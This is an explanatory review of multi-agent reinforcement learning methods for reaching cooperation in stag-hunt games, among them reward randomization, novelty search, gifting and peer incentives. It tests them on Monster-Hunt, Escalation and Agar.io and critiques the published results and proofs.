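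Nguyen and colleagues also trained agents on a 4-by-4 grid. Each agent got 4 points if they caught the stag together and 2 if both took hares. If only one took a hare, it got 3 and the other got 0. Guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate whether they started near the stag or near the hares, while selfish PPO agents did not learn to from either start. When starting near the hares, the guilt-averse agents learned faster than agents with inequity aversion, a penalty for differences between the two agents' rewards.

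Inequity aversion can encourage or discourage cooperation in a stag hunt. With these payoffs the threshold is 2/3. Penalizing an agent by 1 for each point it is ahead lowers the threshold to 1/3, because deserting a hunter becomes less attractive. Applying the same penalty for being behind instead raises it to 5/6, because hunting alone becomes even worse.

The guilt-averse agents had a good deal of help, since they were told after each episode whether each agent's policy had counted as cooperative, and they used the partner's payoffs to calculate the penalty. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) addresses a different weakness, the arbitrary choice of the weight θ, by fitting it to human data, which gives 1.118. It uses a lottery task in which only one agent's choice counts in each round, so it does not test whether guilt helps two agents coordinate.

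### Gifting

A designer who does not control both agents cannot make both of them prosocial. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) left the agents selfish but let them transfer reward to each other. Each agent chose whether to hunt or forage and whether to give its partner a fixed amount, usually 10 points.

In a one-shot game, an agent that gives always loses 10 points and gets nothing in return, so no agent gives at equilibrium. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that gifting neither adds nor removes pure equilibria. Gifting can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach, because they give during training before they learn not to. The proof doesn't apply to repeated games, because an agent can make its behaviour depend on receiving a gift.

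Each game had 1,024 training runs of independent deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action. The reward was 2 for joint hunting and 1 for foraging.

| Payoff for hunting alone | p* | Reached joint hunting without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3/4 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 7/8 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 11/12 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| −6, repeated for ten rounds | 7/8 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

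Gifts helped when the risk was high and slightly hurt when it was low. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder. In fully connected groups with a payoff of −6 for hunting alone, gifts raised the success rate from 7.8 to 12.1 percent with three agents and from 5.1 to 7.4 percent with four.

They explain the benefit by saying that a gift reduces the recipient's risk. This is doubtful in the one-shot game, because the recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift doesn't change the difference in reward between the two. In their calculation with exact policy gradients, the effect has to come from the points the giver loses. This loss shifts the giver towards the two actions that don't include a gift, and a softmax policy raises the probability of the likelier one more. Two agents that initially lean towards hunting can then settle on it before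 the risk makes them switch to foraging.

If starting preferences are random, both agents lean towards hunting about a quarter of the time, whatever the penalty. The success rates with gifts are slightly below this and barely change with the penalty, and about four in five pairs still ended up foraging. Starting preferences may be only part of the explanation, because deep Q-networks learn differently from policy gradient.

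### Newer peer incentives

Gifting is one kind of peer incentive, a scheme in which agents reward or penalise each other. Many such schemes use incentives of a fixed size, which may be too small for the game. In MATE, for example, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) gives payoffs for MATE under which a token must be worth at least d − c to make hunting alone as good as foraging together. In the stag hunt with c = −100, that is 101 points.

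Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, sets the incentive from the difference between the agents' rewards. When one player defects against a cooperator, the exchange swaps their payoffs. In a stag hunt, the same swap would give b to an agent that hunts alone and c to its partner, as if both were selfless. Hunting would then be better whatever the partner did, as long as b is greater than d. But they tested DRIVE only on prisoner's dilemma-type games, and it relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully.

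In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), an agent estimates its partner's reward instead of relying on reports. It predicts how the partner will respond to each action, then applies its own value function with the roles reversed. It adds the resulting estimate to its own value, much as a prosocial agent would. The two agents must have the same actions and the same kind of payoffs, though the payoff amounts can differ.

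In a repeated stag hunt, pairs of these agents reached the best combined reward of 8 in all five runs. QMIX, which learns from the sum of both rewards, did not. Sharing rewards is not necessarily the reason, because QMIX also assumes that an action that looks better for one agent never makes the team worse off. It therefore struggles to represent an action that is good only if the partner matches it.

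Against a selfish PPO learner, an agent that always cooperated averaged 2.9 while its partner averaged 3.8. Morri and colleagues describe such agents as easily exploited, which is misleading in a stag hunt because the partner earns 4 by joining the hunt and only 3 by taking a hare. The averages are consistent with a partner that joined about four hunts in five and earned less itself whenever it didn't.

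They then let the agent switch for a while to a policy that lowers its partner's estimated reward whenever the partner's actions had reduced the agent's own reward too much. With this threat, the pair's combined reward rose to about 8, compared with 4 for two PPO agents. The results were similar whether the agent had trained beforehand or learned alongside its partner. Switching worked no better than always cooperating in a grid game where agents must clean a river so that apples can grow. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helps less when the main problem is coordination.

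An agent may not need to value its partner's reward if it can influence how the partner learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* trains a language model to do this. Without this agent, 90 percent of runs of a repeated stag hunt ended with both players hunting hares, and the average reward was 1.30. With it, both players consistently ended up hunting the stag, for about 3.96 each. In this game, as in Morri and colleagues' stag hunt, hunting is a single action, so the partner only has to decide to join, not learn how.

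## Training under altered rewards and searching for new strategies

A prosocial agent still counts its partner's reward after training ends, but a designer can instead change the rewards for only part of the training. If two agents first learn under rewards that make cooperation easy, each may be a reliable partner by the time the original rewards return, in which case neither gains by ceasing to cooperate. Tang and colleagues apply this in reward-randomized policy gradient (RPG). They draw many sets of rewards at random, without working out in advance which would help, then train agents under each set and keep the pair that does best in the original game.

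### Reward-randomized policy gradient

RPG requires a reward that is a weighted sum of a few features:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ.

Each feature φ describes something that happened in the current step, and its weight w is the number of points it is worth. Monster-Hunt has three features: both agents caught the monster, the agent stepped on an apple, and the agent met the monster alone. Each is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, and the original weights are [5, 2, −2]. New weights change what these events are worth, but not the board or the monster's movements.

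The method has five steps:

1. Draw several sets of weights at random, with each weight between −C and C. In Monster-Hunt, C is 5.
2. For each set, train a separate pair of agents from scratch with PPO.
3. Let every pair play the original game, and keep the pair with the highest score.
4. Switch that pair to the original rewards, but at first train only its value functions.
5. Fine-tune the pair, which means continuing ordinary PPO training under the original rewards.

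Tang and colleagues score a pair of agents by the first agent's average reward. This is sufficient in their games because both agents earned the same reward at every equilibrium they found. If one equilibrium favoured one agent and another favoured its partner, the designer would have to decide how to weight each agent's reward.

The value function is a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO makes an action more likely if the result was better than this estimate. A value function that was trained while apples were worth nothing gives wrong estimates once they are worth 2 points again, and updates based on these estimates could ruin a good policy. Freezing the policy until the estimates are accurate avoids this.

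Fine-tuning on the original rewards also shows whether cooperation is stable. Agents that cooperated only because of the altered weights will drift away from it. Those that keep cooperating do so for the same rewards as any selfish agent, since the altered rewards affect only where fine-tuning starts.

In a risky game, nearly all random networks start in the basin of the safe equilibrium. Repeating ordinary training with different random networks and keeping the best pair would be simpler than changing the reward weights, but it would rarely start outside that basin. Changing the reward weights changes the basins. Tang and colleagues also tried training a single network for all weights in Agar.io, but it behaved almost the same whatever the weights were, so RPG trains a separate pair for each set of weights.

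### How many draws the stag hunt takes

For the one-shot stag hunt, Tang and colleagues prove that a few draws are enough. Their Theorem 2 assumes that all four payoffs are uniformly random between −1 and 1, and that both agents start with uniformly random probabilities of hunting the stag. After N draws, it states, the chance that at least one pair has learned to hunt together is at least

1 − 0.6ᴺ.

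The penalty in the original game does not appear in this formula, because the agents train only on the random payoffs.

The constant 0.6 is slightly too low, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. Hunting the stag is better against a partner who hunts if a > b, and better against a partner who takes hares if c > d. Each inequality holds half the time, independently of the other, so there are four equally likely cases:

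| Random payoffs | What the agents learn | Chance of joint hunting |
|---|---|---|
| a > b and c > d | Both hunt the stag, which is always better | 1 |
| a < b and c < d | Both take hares, which is always better | 0 |
| a > b and c < d | Both choose the same action, stag or hare | 1/2 |
| a < b and c > d | One hunts the stag and the other takes a hare | 0 |

The chance in the third row is one half by symmetry, because the payoffs and starting points are random and the labels "stag" and "hare" are interchangeable. The chance of success per draw is then (1 + 0 + 1/2 + 0)/4 = 3/8. All N draws fail with probability 0.625ᴺ, so the probability of success in the theorem should be 1 − 0.625ᴺ. This is 37.5 percent for a single draw instead of at least 40 percent, and 99.1 percent for ten draws instead of 99.4. The theorem's main point still holds, since the chance of failure shrinks exponentially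 with N.

In their proof, Tang and colleagues wrongly assume that the agents can fail only if at least one agent's slope is negative at the start. Their bound of 0.6 is correct for the probability of a negative starting slope, which is about 0.59, but in the fourth case the agents can also fail when both slopes start out positive. Suppose a = d = 0 and b = c = 0.5, and the agents start by hunting with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Both slopes are positive, but the first agent's probability rises faster. Once it passes one half, the second agent's slope turns negative, and the agents end up choosing different actions. The published conference version has the same constant.

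Even with the corrected constant, ten draws give a 99 percent chance of finding joint hunting. Based on its exact chances of success, policy gradient on the original game takes 111 runs to reach the same confidence at c = −5 and about 24,000 at c = −100. The 3/8 chance per draw also holds if both agents start by hunting half the time, whereas ordinary training from that start always leads to hares at these penalties.

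The theorem illustrates the idea more than it proves the method useful. Each agent has only two actions, so a designer could try all four combinations and see that hunting the stag together scores best. Random rewards become useful when cooperation takes a long series of moves that nobody has written down, and the theorem does not cover such games. It also covers only the search, not the fine-tuning that follows. At c = −100, the agents must hunt the stag with an average probability above 101/102 when the original payoffs return, or fine-tuning will lead them back to catching hares.

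### Results in the stag hunt

Tang and colleagues trained agents with altered payoffs in a ten-round stag hunt. The original payoffs were a = 4, b = 3, c = −50 and d = 1, and with these, ordinary PPO agents always ended up hunting hares. The table gives the two agents' combined score in the original game, averaged over three runs. The maximum score is 80.

| Payoffs during training (a, b, c, d) | Combined score in the original game |
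|---|---|
| 4, 3, −50, 1 (original) | 20.0 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 74.8 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 20.0 |
| 0, 4, 4, 0 | −470.0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 0 | −453.5 |

When only joint hunting is rewarded, hunting is never worse than taking a hare, so the cooperation threshold is zero. The agents learned to hunt together and needed no fine-tuning. Their score was about 5 points short of 80. When one agent takes a hare by mistake, the combined score for that round falls from 8 to −47, so a 5-point shortfall implies about one mistake every ten or eleven games. Each agent therefore hunted about 99.5 percent of the time. This is above the original game's threshold of 51/52, or 98.1 percent, so both still have reason to hunt when the penalty returns.

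The score in the last row does not fit the payoffs. With a = 4, b = 1, c = 4 and d = 0, hunting is better whatever the partner does, so the agents should have scored close to 80. A score of −453.5 means they chose different actions in nearly every round. The table probably contains an error, perhaps in the order of the payoffs, but this does not affect the successful row.

### Results on the grid

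In Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues compared RPG with six other methods, using three runs of each. Besides the exploration methods and full reward sharing, they included the best pair from a population of ordinary PPO pairs the same size as RPG's. Without this control, RPG could have won just by having more attempts. RPG consistently reached a clearly higher reward than all six.

The weights had a large effect on what the agents learned. With [0, 5, 0], they ate apples and avoided the monster. With [5, 0, 0], they moved to the same corner and waited for it. With [5, 0, 2], some runs produced agents that chased the monster together, which is the best strategy, and others produced agents that waited. With [5, 0, 5], the agents learned to cooperate strongly in every run. After selection and fine-tuning, RPG always produced agents that chased the monster together.

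The expected value of meeting the monster early in training helps explain this. If the partner is in a random cell, an encounter is worth −1.72 points on average under the original weights, 0.2 under [5, 0, 0] and 2.12 under [5, 0, 2]. With the altered weights, agents therefore no longer learn to avoid the monster before they have learned to catch it together.

The success of [5, 0, 5] is more surprising, because a catch earns an agent 5 points whether or not its partner is there. But an agent that stays with its partner also gets points for its partner's catches, so both gain by staying together, and neither loses anything while learning to do so.

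About a quarter of uniformly drawn sets of weights reward a joint catch and also make early encounters worthwhile on average, so ten draws would include at least one such set about 95 percent of the time. Some of these sets would still fail because they make apples too attractive.

However, the weights that Tang and colleagues report are whole numbers, many of them zero, which a uniform draw between −5 and 5 would almost never produce. Someone who understands the game could easily choose them by hand, so the experiments are better evidence for altering rewards than for altering them purely at random.

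RPG also worked in a three-agent version of Monster-Hunt, where it reached a much higher reward than both ordinary PPO and the population of PPO pairs, again in three runs. Adding agents does not add features, so the search for weights is no larger.

In Escalation, the two features are whether both agents are on the light and how long their streak is. The original weights are [1, −0.9], and the second must apply only when an agent follows the light alone. Training with [1, 0], which removes the penalty, already produced the best equilibrium, and other weights produced other equilibria, so Tang and colleagues skipped fine-tuning. Their results therefore don't show whether the agents would keep cooperating if they trained further with the penalty. The earlier estimate, for a version in which a broken streak ends the game, was that following the light for all 50 steps is the best response only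 if the partner slips on less than about 2.2 percent of its moves.

Random search is more useful when nobody knows which reward is the obstacle. A designer who suspects the penalty can remove it directly. Yasir and colleagues did something similar when they removed the reward for plants, trained agents to hunt, and then restored the original rewards.

### Rewarding unfamiliar behaviour

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cooperative equilibria without changing the weights of individual events. Their method, reward-switching policy optimization (RSPO), trains one policy after another. The first round is ordinary PPO, which usually finds the safe equilibrium. In each later round, the new policy receives the game's reward only if it behaves differently enough from all earlier policies.

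The measure of difference is how unlikely an old policy would have been to choose the same actions. Let τ be one episode, with states sₜ and actions aₜ. Its negative log-likelihood under an old policy πⱼ is

NLL(τ; πⱼ) = −Σₜ log πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ).

This number is small if the old policy would probably have made the same moves, and large if it would not. Let Aⱼ be 1 if the number is at least a threshold δⱼ, and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 only if the episode passes this test for every old policy. RSPO then maximises the expected value of

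A × Σₜ γᵗrₜ + λ × Σⱼ (1 − Aⱼ) × NLL(τ; πⱼ),

where rₜ is the game's reward and λ sets the strength of the novelty reward. An episode that is different enough earns the game's reward. Any other episode earns nothing from the game, only a reward for moves that the old policies would be unlikely to make.

Suppose an old policy gives one of five moves a probability of 96 percent and each of the others 1 percent. A 50-step episode that always uses the most likely move has a negative log-likelihood of about 2 under that policy, while an agent moving at random averages about 185. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold for these games at 0.6 times the random agent's value, which is about 111 here. An episode passes if at least 24 of its 50 moves differ from the old policy's most likely moves.

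A new, nearly random policy therefore passes the test at first. As it learns to eat apples, it acts more like the first policy, until its episodes fail the test and it stops getting any reward for apples. The novelty reward then pushes it towards other behaviour. Once its episodes pass again, it trains on the game's reward alone, so the final policy should be good at the game as well as unusual.

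With many old policies, the novelty reward can jump from one episode to the next, depending on which tests the episode fails. In longer searches, Zhou and colleagues therefore replace each Aⱼ in the novelty reward with its average over a batch of episodes, which makes training more stable.

They also prove that maximising this objective gives the same result as maximising the game's reward while strictly requiring every episode to be different enough. But the proof assumes that the game has several different policies that are all optimal. The equilibria of Monster-Hunt differ greatly in value, so the proof does not apply to it, and the evidence that RSPO works there comes from experiments.

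### Why surprising rewards help in Monster-Hunt

In Monster-Hunt, Zhou and colleagues add a second novelty reward. After each round, they train a network to predict the rewards the new policy receives. If the agents' behaviour in a later episode is too similar to that policy's, they also earn the square of the network's prediction error at each step. The agents therefore earn more where the reward differs from what the old policy's experience would suggest.

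Squaring the error rewards even meeting the monster alone, which Zhou and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the first policy eats apples and avoids the monster, so the network predicts a reward of 0 for meeting it. A joint catch then brings a novelty reward of 5² = 25, and meeting the monster alone brings (−2)² = 4. If the partner is in a random cell, an encounter is worth 4.84 on average instead of −1.72. The penalty has become a bonus, much as in RPG's successful weights. The penalty returns when the episodes are different enough to earn the game's reward.

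This probably helps RSPO more than novelty in general does. The exploration bonuses in the earlier experiments added to the game's reward without removing the penalty, so agents still lost points for approaching the monster. An agent training with RSPO can meet the monster alone many times without learning to avoid it.

Zhou and colleagues ran each method for 20 rounds and recorded which of the four types of equilibrium it found:

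| Method | Apple | Corner | Edge | Chase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RPG | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| MAVEN | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary PPO, RND or DIPG | Yes | No | No | No |

DIPG, or diversity-inducing policy gradient, also trains policies one after another, but in every episode it adds a bonus for visiting different states. MAVEN's result shows that at least one general exploration method can reach cooperation in this game, though only the weaker form in which agents wait in a corner. The table does not show how often each method found a strategy, so it is weak evidence about reliability.

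Zhou and colleagues then removed parts of RSPO, and none of the reduced versions found the chase. Without the novelty reward, most episodes failed the test throughout training, so the agents had little to learn from. Without switching, the agents received both kinds of reward in every episode, and a permanent novelty reward can pull a policy away from the best way to play.

The third reduced version kept the reward for unlikely moves but dropped the one for surprising rewards. It had difficulty finding strategies other than waiting, because agents can wait in many places. A policy that waits in one of the 16 border cells can look new to an agent that has only waited in others. If each round found just one more waiting place, few of the 20 rounds would be left for other strategies. The dropped reward helps because waiting strategies bring similar rewards, which the network predicts well after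 a few rounds.

Some games do not need the novelty reward. In a navigation task with one agent and four goals, RSPO found a route to every goal without it. No goal carried a penalty, and once the known goals stopped giving rewards, ordinary exploration was enough to reach another.

### Escalation

Zhou and colleagues ran Escalation three times. In its second round, directly after finding the safe equilibrium, RSPO learned to follow the light for the whole episode. Ordinary PPO, DIPG and RND found no cooperative equilibrium.

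The squared prediction error may also help here. If the network predicts no reward on the light, each joint step brings a novelty reward of 1. An agent whose partner leaves after ten joint steps loses 9 points in the game but would receive a novelty reward of 81. Long streaks are therefore attractive at this stage of training, even with an unreliable partner.

Over ten rounds, RSPO found 7.7 different equilibria on average. The evolutionary method PGA-MAP-Elites found all ten that it searched for. It groups policies by a description of behaviour that the designer supplies, and keeps the best policy in each group. In Escalation, Zhou and colleagues described a policy by its number of joint steps, so each group matched one equilibrium and the description already contained most of the answer. They could not find a good description for Monster-Hunt, where waiting and chasing differ in how the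 agents move over time.

### What RPG and RSPO require

RPG requires the designer to know which events earn reward and to be able to change how much each earns. This is easy for someone who wrote the game, but impossible if the reward comes from a program the designer cannot inspect or from people who judge the result as a whole. The search also becomes harder as features are added. If cooperation emerged only when ten weights all had the right sign, one random draw in 1,024 would succeed.

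RSPO needs only the reward itself, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as the first method to learn the best strategy in these games without game-specific knowledge. But it has its own settings, including the threshold. Zhou and colleagues recommend adjusting it so that the share of episodes that pass the test drops early in a round, then rises quickly and smoothly until nearly all pass. In a simulated walking task, a low threshold let every episode through at the start, and the new policy ended up much like the old one. A high threshold rejected so many episodes that the agent spent much of its training learning only to behave differently.

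It is also hard to know when to stop searching. In Monster-Hunt, researchers already knew that the chase was the best strategy. In an unfamiliar game, ten rounds that found only waiting strategies would look like a completed search, even if a better strategy was still missing. RPG has a similar weakness, because another draw could always lead to a better strategy. But its draws are independent, so they can run at the same time, whereas each round of RSPO depends on the ones before it.

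The two sets of results are also not directly comparable. Tang and colleagues train two agents with separate networks, while Zhou and colleagues describe RSPO with one policy shared by both agents, which makes coordination easier. It is unclear whether apples in Zhou and colleagues' version of the game are worth 2 points or 1. They also ran RPG on that version, so the comparison in their table is fair, but it does not show how RSPO would have done in the original experiments.

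The edge strategies that RPG missed do not matter to someone who only wants the best equilibrium, but they matter more for studying everything that agents might do or for training an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

### When different actions lead to the same behaviour

RSPO's basic test compares actions, but different actions can have the same effect. Under Tang and colleagues' rules, an agent in a corner can wait by moving into either wall. If one policy always moves into one wall and a second always moves into the other, the agent stays in place under both, but RSPO could treat the second policy as a new strategy because its actions differ.

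SIPO, a later method from some of the same researchers, addresses this problem. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a football player far from the ball who moves at random. Judged by actions, the team seems to have a new strategy, although its attack hasn't changed. SIPO instead measures the distance between the states that two policies visit. It also replaces RSPO's switch with a novelty reward that applies in every episode and becomes stronger during training if the policy is still too similar to earlier ones.

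Fu and colleagues trained four policies with each method in three football scenarios and counted the different passing strategies each method found. The table gives averages over three runs. The version "with filtering" measures distance between states but uses a switch like RSPO's.

| Scenario | SIPO | SIPO with filtering | RSPO | Ordinary restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
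| Counterattack | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Corner kick | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

RSPO found fewer strategies than ordinary training with different random networks in two of the three scenarios. Measuring distance between states did not help when combined with reward switching, so the switching seems to be the problem in football. RSPO's success on a small grid may therefore not carry over to larger games.

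Fu and colleagues also compared training policies one after another with training them all at once, while requiring them to differ. In a navigation task with five landmarks, training in sequence found an average of 4.5 landmarks and training all at once found 2.2. They prove that policies trained in sequence can earn at least as much total reward as the best joint solution if they only have to differ by half as much. The proof assumes that every round finds the best policy available, which learners fail to do in a stag hunt.

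They did not test SIPO on the stag hunt grids, and the football results are a poor guide to those grids because football teammates all share the same reward. Distance between states could even be misleading in Monster-Hunt. Two agents waiting in one corner are as far as possible from two agents waiting in the opposite corner, so SIPO might try several corners before it found the strategy of chasing the monster.

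Another solution is to let the designer define what counts as different. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) did this at the games company Electronic Arts in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, to find weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of an ice hockey game. Their method, RAID, also trains one agent after another. A goal earns no reward if an earlier agent scored with the same type of shot from within 2 metres of the same spot.

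In 20 separate runs of ordinary training, the agents found only two ways to score. Ten rounds of RAID found those two and eight more, in about 14 hours on a single computer. The developers recognised six of the strategies as weaknesses that human testers had already found.

RAID gives zero novelty reward for a familiar strategy. That failed in Monster-Hunt, but Fuchs and colleagues use a learning algorithm that explores widely, and they also reward an agent for moving the puck towards the goal. The main difference, however, is that the hockey agent has no partner and loses little from a failed shot, so it needs new ideas but not trust. A similar rule for Monster-Hunt could withhold the reward for catching the monster in a cell where earlier agents had waited. That would quickly rule out known waiting places, but it would not protect an agent from meeting the monster alone.

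### Newer tests of the same games

Researchers have tested several later methods on the two grids or close variants of them. Many of these methods change how a learner treats risk instead of searching for new strategies. *Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2022) and *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2023) both use Monster-Hunt and Escalation, but raise the penalty for meeting the monster alone from 2 to 10 points. For an agent one step from both the monster and an apple, this raises the cooperation threshold from 4/7 to 4/5.

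More recent training methods are often tested on other stag hunts. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) uses a repeated matrix game, and *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* uses its own 9-by-9 grid. Without a shared test, it is hard to tell whether these methods would do better than RPG or RSPO.

Monster-Hunt has also been used to test models that do not train on it. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models that process both images and text on ten games, including this one. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best known play scores 100, the highest score in Monster-Hunt was 24.9, and six models scored below 5. Stronger models have since replaced them, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

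The two reasoning models that Xu and colleagues examined closely mostly ate apples alone, although nobody had trained them on early encounters with the monster. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an openly available model, took the risk of hunting together more often, but its score of 19.6 was no better than theirs. In a separate test on Monster-Hunt positions, it predicted another player's next move correctly 27.2 percent of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would, while OpenAI's o3 was correct 57.5 percent of the time. Qwen may have been trying to cooperate without being able to predict where its partner was going.

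## Agar.io: cooperation beside a partner who can eat you

In Agar.io, the third game that Tang and colleagues studied, an agent can eat its partner and keep the points, whereas an agent that deserts its partner in Monster-Hunt or Escalation gains nothing from the partner's loss.

### The rules and why closeness matters

Agar.io is an online game from 2015 in which players steer round cells around a dish and grow by eating smaller ones. Tang and colleagues reduced it to seven players. Two are learning agents, and the other five follow a script that makes them flee when an agent comes near. The main rules are:

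- At each step, an agent chooses a point for its cells to move towards and decides whether to split.
- A cell that touches another player's cell eats it if it is at least 1.2 times as large, and gains all of its mass.
- Larger cells move more slowly.
- Splitting turns each large enough cell into two halves, which shoot forward briefly and merge again later.
- A scripted player that loses all its cells returns at a random place. A learning agent that loses all its cells is out of the game.

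An agent's reward is the mass it gains. The learning agents start out larger than the scripted cells, so they do almost all the hunting, but their size also makes them slower than their prey. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) describes another research version of Agar.io, in which speed is proportional to mass^(−0.439), so a cell with a quarter of an agent's mass moves 1.84 times as fast. An agent hunting alone has to trap its prey against the border or split and lunge at it, which takes good aim. Two agents can approach from opposite sides, so that prey fleeing from one runs into the other.

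To close the gap, the agents must also move close to each other. This is safe while they are about the same size. An agent with a mass of 100 can eat one with a mass of 80 but not one with a mass of 90. Only the agent that touches the prey gains its mass, so a successful joint hunt can leave one agent large enough to eat the other.

The smaller agent is safer at a distance. Under the speed rule above, an agent just large enough to eat its partner is about 8 percent slower, so a partner with a head start can outrun it, but one already within reach may not get away.

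Splitting can help or hurt the attacker. If "1.2 times as large" refers to mass, an agent needs 2.4 times its partner's mass before one of its halves can eat the partner whole. But if an agent of mass 100 splits into two cells of 50, a partner of mass 60 can eat one of them.

### Why betrayal is tempting

An agent that attacks gains its partner's mass, m, at once. It then has to hunt alone. Let V be the reward it could expect from the rest of the game with its partner, and W the reward it could expect without it. Ignoring discounting, eating the partner pays if

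m > V − W.

The game therefore has greed as well as fear. An attacker gains more from eating a larger partner, as long as the attacker is still at least 1.2 times as large. The advantage of having a partner, V − W, also shrinks as the episode runs out, so an agent that can tell the end is near has little reason not to attack.

Unlike a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a partner that has lost all its cells cannot punish its attacker. But the attacker loses the partner's help with hunting, which may be enough to deter an attack early in the game.

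Tang and colleagues infer the cooperative equilibria from what trained agents do, as they did in Monster-Hunt, without proving that these are equilibria. When they fine-tuned cooperative agents on the original rewards, the agents continued to hunt together. This is evidence that no small change in behaviour was clearly profitable, but it does not rule out a profitable large change, such as hunting together for most of the episode and eating the partner at the end.

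### How ordinary training ends in hunting apart

Tang and colleagues use two settings. In the standard setting, an agent earns a point for each unit of mass it gains and loses a point for each unit it loses. In the aggressive setting, it loses no points for losing mass.

In the standard setting, ordinary training typically goes through three stages. The agents first learn to catch scripted cells, sometimes while the other agent is nearby. Then one agent happens to run into a smaller partner and eats it, and the large immediate reward makes the agents more aggressive. In the end they stay apart and hunt alone.

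The agents share one network, so it learns from both sides of an attack. The larger agent's experience makes attacks more likely, and the smaller agent's loss makes smaller agents more likely to keep their distance. In the one-shot stag hunt, agents give up on cooperation because the average result is bad, but in Agar.io a single very good result for one agent can be enough to start the decline in cooperation.

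### What the altered rewards do

Tang and colleagues apply RPG, their method of training under altered rewards, by varying two weights. The first sets how much of the usual reward an agent gets for eating its partner, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The second sets how far the agents share their rewards, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The original game has weights [1, 0].

In the standard setting, the weights [1, 1] reliably led to cooperation. If one agent eats m units of the other, the attacker gains m points and the victim loses m. With full sharing, the gain and loss cancel out, so an attack earns nothing directly and may leave the pair with one fewer hunter. These agents averaged about 2.2 cooperative catches (catches made with the partner close by). Fine-tuning reduced this to about 2.0 but raised the reward, because the agents balanced joint and solo hunting better.

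The same weights failed in the aggressive setting. There the attacker gains m points and the victim loses none, so every attack makes both agents better off once they share rewards. The agents learned a strategy that Tang and colleagues call Sacrifice. The smaller agent hardly hunts, and instead waits in a corner for the larger one to eat it. Other weights produced other behaviour:

| Weights in the aggressive setting | Main behaviour | Cooperative catches |
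|---|---|---|
| [1, 1] | Sacrifice | 0.03 |
| [0.5, 1] | Mutual sacrifice in some runs, cooperation or Sacrifice in others | 0.55 |
| [0, 1] | Joint hunting | 2.33 |
| [0, 0] | Joint hunting with more aggression | 1.60 |

In both of the last two rows, eating the partner earns nothing. The agents learned to hunt together with or without shared rewards, so in this setting removing the reward for eating the partner mattered more than making the agents prosocial.

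### Mutual sacrifice

In mutual sacrifice, which Tang and colleagues also call Perpetual, the agents take turns feeding each other. Both first hunt alone until they are large enough. One then splits, and the other eats some of its cells but leaves it alive. The agent that lost mass hunts until it has grown again, and then the larger agent splits.

Suppose both agents have a mass of 100. The first splits into two cells of 50 and the second eats one of them, which leaves masses of 50 and 150. The first agent catches 40 units of prey and grows to 90. The second now splits into two cells of 75, and the first eats one. The points differ greatly between the two settings:

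| | First agent | Second agent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | 40 + 75 − 50 = 65 | 50 − 75 = −25 | 40 |
| Aggressive setting | 40 + 75 = 115 | 50 | 165 |

In the standard setting, the agents' combined reward equals the amount of prey they caught. In the aggressive setting, they earn another 125 points by passing mass back and forth. The name "Perpetual" refers to a perpetual motion machine, which fits because the agents can keep earning points this way without producing much new mass.

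This takes a kind of trust, because the agent that splits first gets no points for doing so, and its partner could eat all of its cells and remove it from the game. But it is a different problem from hunting in a pair, and it exists only because the reward in the aggressive setting includes gains but not losses.

### How much RPG improves on ordinary training

Tang and colleagues compared RPG with a single ordinary run and with the best of a population of ordinary runs (four in the standard setting and five in the aggressive one). Each number is the average reward over three repetitions with different random seeds.

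| Setting | Single ordinary run | Best of the population | RPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Aggressive | 3.6 | 3.3 | 8.9 |

RPG has the highest reward in both rows, but in the standard setting most of the improvement comes from picking the best of four ordinary runs, which raises the reward by 2.7 points. Altering the rewards adds another 0.5.

Good ordinary runs can't be very rare either. If only one run in twenty did well, a set of four would include a good one 19 percent of the time, and the average for the best of four would stay close to the average for a single run. These good runs are hard to reconcile with the claim in the abstract of Tang and colleagues' paper that standard policy gradient methods always converge to the same suboptimal equilibrium.

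The 0.5 points may also be partly noise, since differences of this size mean little with three seeds. In the aggressive setting, the best of five runs scored 0.3 points lower than a single run, which should not happen on average if the selection works.

The improvement in the aggressive setting is too large to dismiss as noise. RPG earned about two and a half times as much reward as a single ordinary run, and neither the population nor random network distillation found a cooperative strategy there. But an agent in this setting loses no points when its partner eats it, so the result is weaker evidence that RPG overcomes a lack of trust.

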